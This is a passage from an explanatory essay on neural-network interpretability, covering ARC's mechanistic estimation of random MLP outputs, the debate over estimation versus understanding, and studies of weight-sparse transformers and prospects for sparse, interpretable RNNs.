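ARC's main advance since then is on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of feedforward networks with random weights on normally distributed inputs, without running the networks. The method starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the means and covariances of the neurons and then finer corrections to the bell curve, called cumulants.

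For a network of width n with fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, the time the method needs to reach a small enough target error ε provably grows as n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The evidence for ReLU networks is experimental. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the best versions of the method were about 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling, and their advantage was even larger for rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples require, they estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than one in 5,695 to within 30%.

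M(16,10) is a bad fit for this method. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small, nearly unrelated contributions, so the distribution of its total stays close to a bell curve, but neuron 2 in M(16,10) adds up only two. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) explains that in a trained network a few of the finer corrections can become important, and the method does not identify which ones to track.

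The depth and width of M(16,10) also make the method less likely to work. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the number of neurons per layer and K is the highest order of correction. Their four-layer network has L/n = 1/64. Unrolled, M(16,10) has ten layers of 16 neurons, so L/n = 0.625. At K = 3, that makes the bound 64,000 times larger than for their network. The comparison is rough because the formula is for random feedforward networks, but it suggests that the method would work poorly even if M(16,10) had random weights. Wu and colleagues list deep, narrow and trained networks as open problems.

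Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, extended the approach to other random problems, such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas, but again nothing in those problems is learned. In June 2026, ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* introduced a contest for better estimates on random networks. The warm-up round used networks with eight hidden layers, but ARC expected to change that setup in later rounds, which were to have a total prize pool of at least $100,000. The announcement described estimation for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". ARC hopes to estimate for trained networks by updating an estimate at each step of training. Winer (2026), *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a plan to detect structure as it forms during training and convert it into advice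 for the estimator.

The original challenge, to match sampling on M(16,10), therefore still seems unsolved. ARC said it would regard a solution as a major research breakthrough. It has also published five more networks of the same design, trained from different random seeds, and a good method should work on those too.

### Whether the standard is too strict

People usually say they understand a mechanism when they can describe its parts, predict what happens if one of them changes, and perhaps build another. A doctor can explain how a heart valve works without being able to calculate how often valves fail. By that standard, finding the running maximum in M(16,10) counts as understanding, and so does Primozic's account of his 422-parameter binary adder, although he did not derive its accuracy from the weights. ARC's boundary falls between 32 and 432 parameters partly because its standard is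 stricter.

ARC replies that understanding should be useful in a measurable way. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of an output that occurs only when three independent conditions all hold. If each has a probability of one in a million, the output has a probability of one in 10¹⁸, and observing it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately and multiply the results, using about three million runs in total. ARC wants to use such estimates to find dangerous behaviour that is too rare to show up in tests of AI systems, and a plausible description of the parts is not enough for that.

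This is a good reason to want estimates, but a weaker one for equating them with understanding. Wu and colleagues' method gives accurate estimates for random networks, but it doesn't produce a program that a person could read. ARC largely accepts this, calling its own approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability".

The two standards hardly differ for many bonsai networks. The latch's six-row table is a readable explanation and also a mechanistic estimate, since it shows that the accuracy is exactly 100%. The standards differ more when a network stores inexact values and is sometimes wrong, as most larger networks do.

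## Whether sparsity keeps helping in larger networks

ARC's 432-parameter network was dense, so its failure doesn't show how far sparsity could raise the limit. The best evidence on larger sparse networks comes from image classifiers and language models, almost none of which are recurrent.

### A digit classifier with 539 weights

An early study tried to read a pruned network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons, 26,432 weights and an accuracy above 95%. The researchers pruned it to 539 weights (2%), and it still classified 90.5% of test images correctly. But the full graph had 963 nodes and 1,173 edges, and they could learn little from it.

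They then drew each first-layer neuron's weights as a small picture with one coloured dot per pixel. These pictures were readable however many weights they contained, so they stopped pruning that layer and pruned only the later ones. The new network kept 95% of its original weights, was 93.5% accurate and had a much simpler graph. The total number of weights was therefore a poor measure of how readable the network was.

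The graph showed, for example, that the score for the digit 2 never changed, so the network answered "2" by ruling out the other digits. A reader of the published graph also noticed that the network distinguished 7s from 1s partly by pixels near the bottom edge. Each image is centred on the digit's centre of mass, so a top-heavy 7 reaches lower than a 1 can.

The method did badly on a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image. Even with only 187 weights left, the graph for one digit had 1,659 nodes, because each filter weight was repeated at every position. The graph of an unrolled RNN would grow in the same way, with weights repeated at every time step. Bonsai graphs avoid this by showing one step and using dashed edges for the rest.

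In the discussion that followed, someone asked whether a network trained to be sparse differs from one pruned after training, especially in how easy it is to interpret. The study had not tested this.

### Forcing a language model to use few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small, sparse Transformers to predict the next piece of Python code. In a Transformer, attention layers copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and MLP layers apply ordinary neurons at each position. At each position, all the layers read from and write to a shared list of numbers called residual channels.

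After every update, the training program keeps the largest weights in each table and sets the others to zero, without using a sparsity penalty. It starts with a dense model and keeps fewer weights over the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can come back if a later update makes it large enough. The program also zeroes about three quarters of the activations. Because the zeros are exact, nobody has to choose a threshold afterwards. The team also tried a smooth penalty on the number of nonzero weights, which has the same aim as Primozic's nearly flat penalty. On a toy language task, the smooth penalty gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity.

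These models are still too large to draw, so Gao and colleagues looked at one task at a time. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of nodes that could reach a target loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They gave every node an on/off switch and trained the switches to reduce the task loss plus the number of nodes left on. A node that was off was fixed at its average value over the training data.

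In the opposite test, freezing the circuit and leaving everything else on made the model do the task badly. Circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well.

### Twelve nodes and nine edges

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quote, while another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the current position, where its sign determines which closing quote the model outputs.

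The circuit's two neurons and its attention channels have 41 edges, 32 of which are not used for this task. The team was optimistic that someone could find a circuit like this without knowing the task in advance.

Explaining a circuit took roughly one researcher-day, including the time to remove leftover nodes by hand and test what the remaining ones did. The team explained three circuits, which they picked because they looked simple. The circuits for the other 17 tasks might well take longer to explain.

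Another of the three circuits handles nested brackets by averaging an "opening bracket" signal over all the text so far, whereas Primozic's RNN counts brackets. A later attention head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The average gets diluted as the text grows, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would omit the second closing bracket on long nested lists. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also cause errors in the sparse model by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. An RNN that counts brackets would avoid dilution, although its count can drift.

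The drawing of the bracket circuit has only seven nodes and four edges. But its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the team left out another 59 channels and neurons with 1,217 edges. They thought this circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task.

### What sparsity costs

If the total size of the model stays the same, zeroing more weights makes circuits smaller and predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and predictions better, because each neuron then has fewer edges. The extra width slightly lengthens the model's description, which has to include the position of each nonzero weight. Doubling the number of possible positions adds about one bit per nonzero weight.

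Gao and colleagues could not get far beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because current hardware is faster at dense computation. Nvidia's H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations a second on dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose cores, which can handle scattered weights. Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to train the most capable models this way, but they hope for a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

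This extra computation matters little for a network with 16 neurons. People who grow bonsai networks may care more that training the language models for longer improved their predictions but generally made their circuits larger. Primozic's graphs, by contrast, became much sparser late in training. The difference may come from the method. Removing edges continues to lower Primozic's penalty throughout training, whereas a model with a fixed number of weights doesn't improve its training objective by using fewer.

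### Circuits that misrepresent the model

A small circuit can do a task differently from the full model. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But the same search also found a circuit for a nonsense task the model had never learned, which was to follow a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". That circuit had about 30 nodes and was over 95% accurate, while the circuit for the sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", had about ten nodes.

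In other circuits, nodes changed their meaning. One node responded to female names in the pruned model and to male names in the original. Drori also repeated one search 100 times, using sentences with two people of opposite genders in which the pronoun had to match the first person. Many of the resulting circuits got every sentence wrong when both people had the same gender, while the full model got 81% right. Those circuits had probably learned to pick the opposite of the second person's gender.

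Drori switched off nodes by setting them to zero, while OpenAI set them to their average values. Using zero gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The results are evidence against this way of finding circuits, but Drori says they have little bearing on sparse training itself. They also apply less to bonsai networks, because Primozic prunes the whole network for the one task it was trained on. The final graph is a complete network that anyone can run, and the only larger model it could misrepresent is the slightly denser one before pruning.

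### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can also study what each surviving weight does without choosing a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. They then used a language model to write up to 100 short Python functions as attempts to describe when the weight matters. For one weight, the best function checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".

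To test a function, they removed the weight everywhere and restored it only where the function returned true. This had to undo at least 75% of the damage. Restoring the weight everywhere else had to undo at most 25%, and the function could be true at no more than half of all positions. They then repeated the test on text that had played no part in writing the function:

| Model | Weights that passed on one new text | Weights that passed reliably across ten |
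|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights in the MLP layers. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, but the last column is a better measure because it excludes weights that passed by chance. The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because those two models share an architecture and training text. Sparsity raised the share of explained weights about sixfold, but nine out of ten remained unexplained.

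Passing the test also shows only when a weight matters, not what it does. Most of the functions depend on a single word or its neighbours, and none tracks a state such as being inside an open string.

### Small circuits by other routes

Pruning a finished model does not seem to give the same benefit as sparse training. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a vision Transformer and then retrained it. The remaining weights fell into more clearly separated groups, but the circuits for recognising single classes, such as alligators, did not shrink. These circuits contained an average of 15% of the nodes, or about 11,000, in the dense model and were slightly larger in the models pruned by the main method.

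This comes closest to answering the question about trained and pruned sparsity, but the comparison is loose. Zhang studied images, kept at least a tenth of the weights and counted nodes, while Gao and colleagues studied code, kept as few as one weight in 1,000 and counted edges. Bonsai networks are closer to Gao and colleagues' case because the penalty acts throughout training.

A dense model may also contain sparse structure that isn't visible in its individual neurons. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced each weight table W with a product of two sparse tables, W ≈ AB, which creates a new set of units between A and B, each with only a few edges. They did this for all 48 attention and MLP tables in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, then retrained the remaining weights. The result predicted text as well as a model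 they had trained sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights (a loss of 3.44 against 3.45), and it needed less than 1% as much training text. On two tasks, its circuits were about as small as those from the model trained sparse, and on two others the model trained sparse gave no useful circuit. Exact factorisations with dense tables needed more edges, so the sparsity itself helped. On a model with 27 billion parameters, they replaced only one table.

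Dense models can already have fairly small circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject.

A network can have sparse activations instead of sparse weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing at most eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. They then looked for the circuits behind 15 individual predictions. For 14 of these, a circuit of at most 50 neurons came within 5% of the model's own probability, and the median circuit size was 12 neurons.

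That count isn't directly comparable to the string-closing circuit's 12 nodes, because each of these circuits explains one prediction on one sentence and includes only MLP neurons, leaving out attention. The weights are also dense. Every neuron reads from 256 channels and writes to 256, so 12 neurons have 6,144 weights, while the string-closing circuit has nine edges. A reader can tell what each neuron responds to but can't trace how it computes its response.

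### What recurrence adds

Some of this should carry over to RNNs. Keeping only the largest weights works on any weight table, and so does searching for circuits with switches. There is also evidence that width helps. *A Practical Sparse Approximation for Real Time Recurrent Learning* (2020) compared GRU language models with equal numbers of weights. The tables were 75% sparse with 256 units, 93.8% with 512 and 98.4% with 1,024, and the larger, sparser networks always predicted better. Gao and colleagues found this too, but they also found that the circuits got smaller, which is untested in RNNs.

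Errors are a bigger problem in RNNs than in Transformers, because a stored value in an RNN can pass through the same slightly wrong weight hundreds of times. A Transformer also uses the same weights at every position, but a value passes through each layer only once on its way to a prediction, and most of the OpenAI models have eight layers. The factorised GPT-2 had a mild form of the problem before retraining, when small errors in each table added up across the layers and raised the loss to 3.90.

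Ablation is also harder to interpret. Freezing one state affects every later state, so the rest of the network soon runs on values that don't normally occur. For example, a parity state that switches between −1 and 1 averages about 0, the value at which the Ameo parity neuron gets stuck. The tests for single weights would also need to change, because a weight that stores a bit in an RNN may matter only many steps later, and a function based on neighbouring words would miss this.

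Training is the other obstacle. Gao and colleagues had to cap the size of the gradients to keep training stable, even though their networks weren't recurrent. A cap would help with the exploding gradients in Primozic's larger RNNs but not with the vanishing ones. Standard sparse training methods also do poorly on RNNs, according to *Selfish Sparse RNN Training*, so Liu and colleagues designed their own.

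Researchers have built large sparse RNNs for years, but they used sparsity to make the networks smaller and faster. *Exploring Sparsity in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) pruned recurrent layers during training so that they would fit in fast memory, and *Block-Sparse Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) removed whole blocks of weights from speech recognition models. Nobody appears to have trained a weight-sparse RNN to be interpretable and published the result for anything larger than a toy network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists transfer beyond Transformers among the field's open problems.

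The 1,024-unit GRU would be a reasonable place to start. Each unit has about 16 incoming weights in each recurrent table, as many as a neuron in ARC's 432-parameter network, but the GRU has 64 times as many units.
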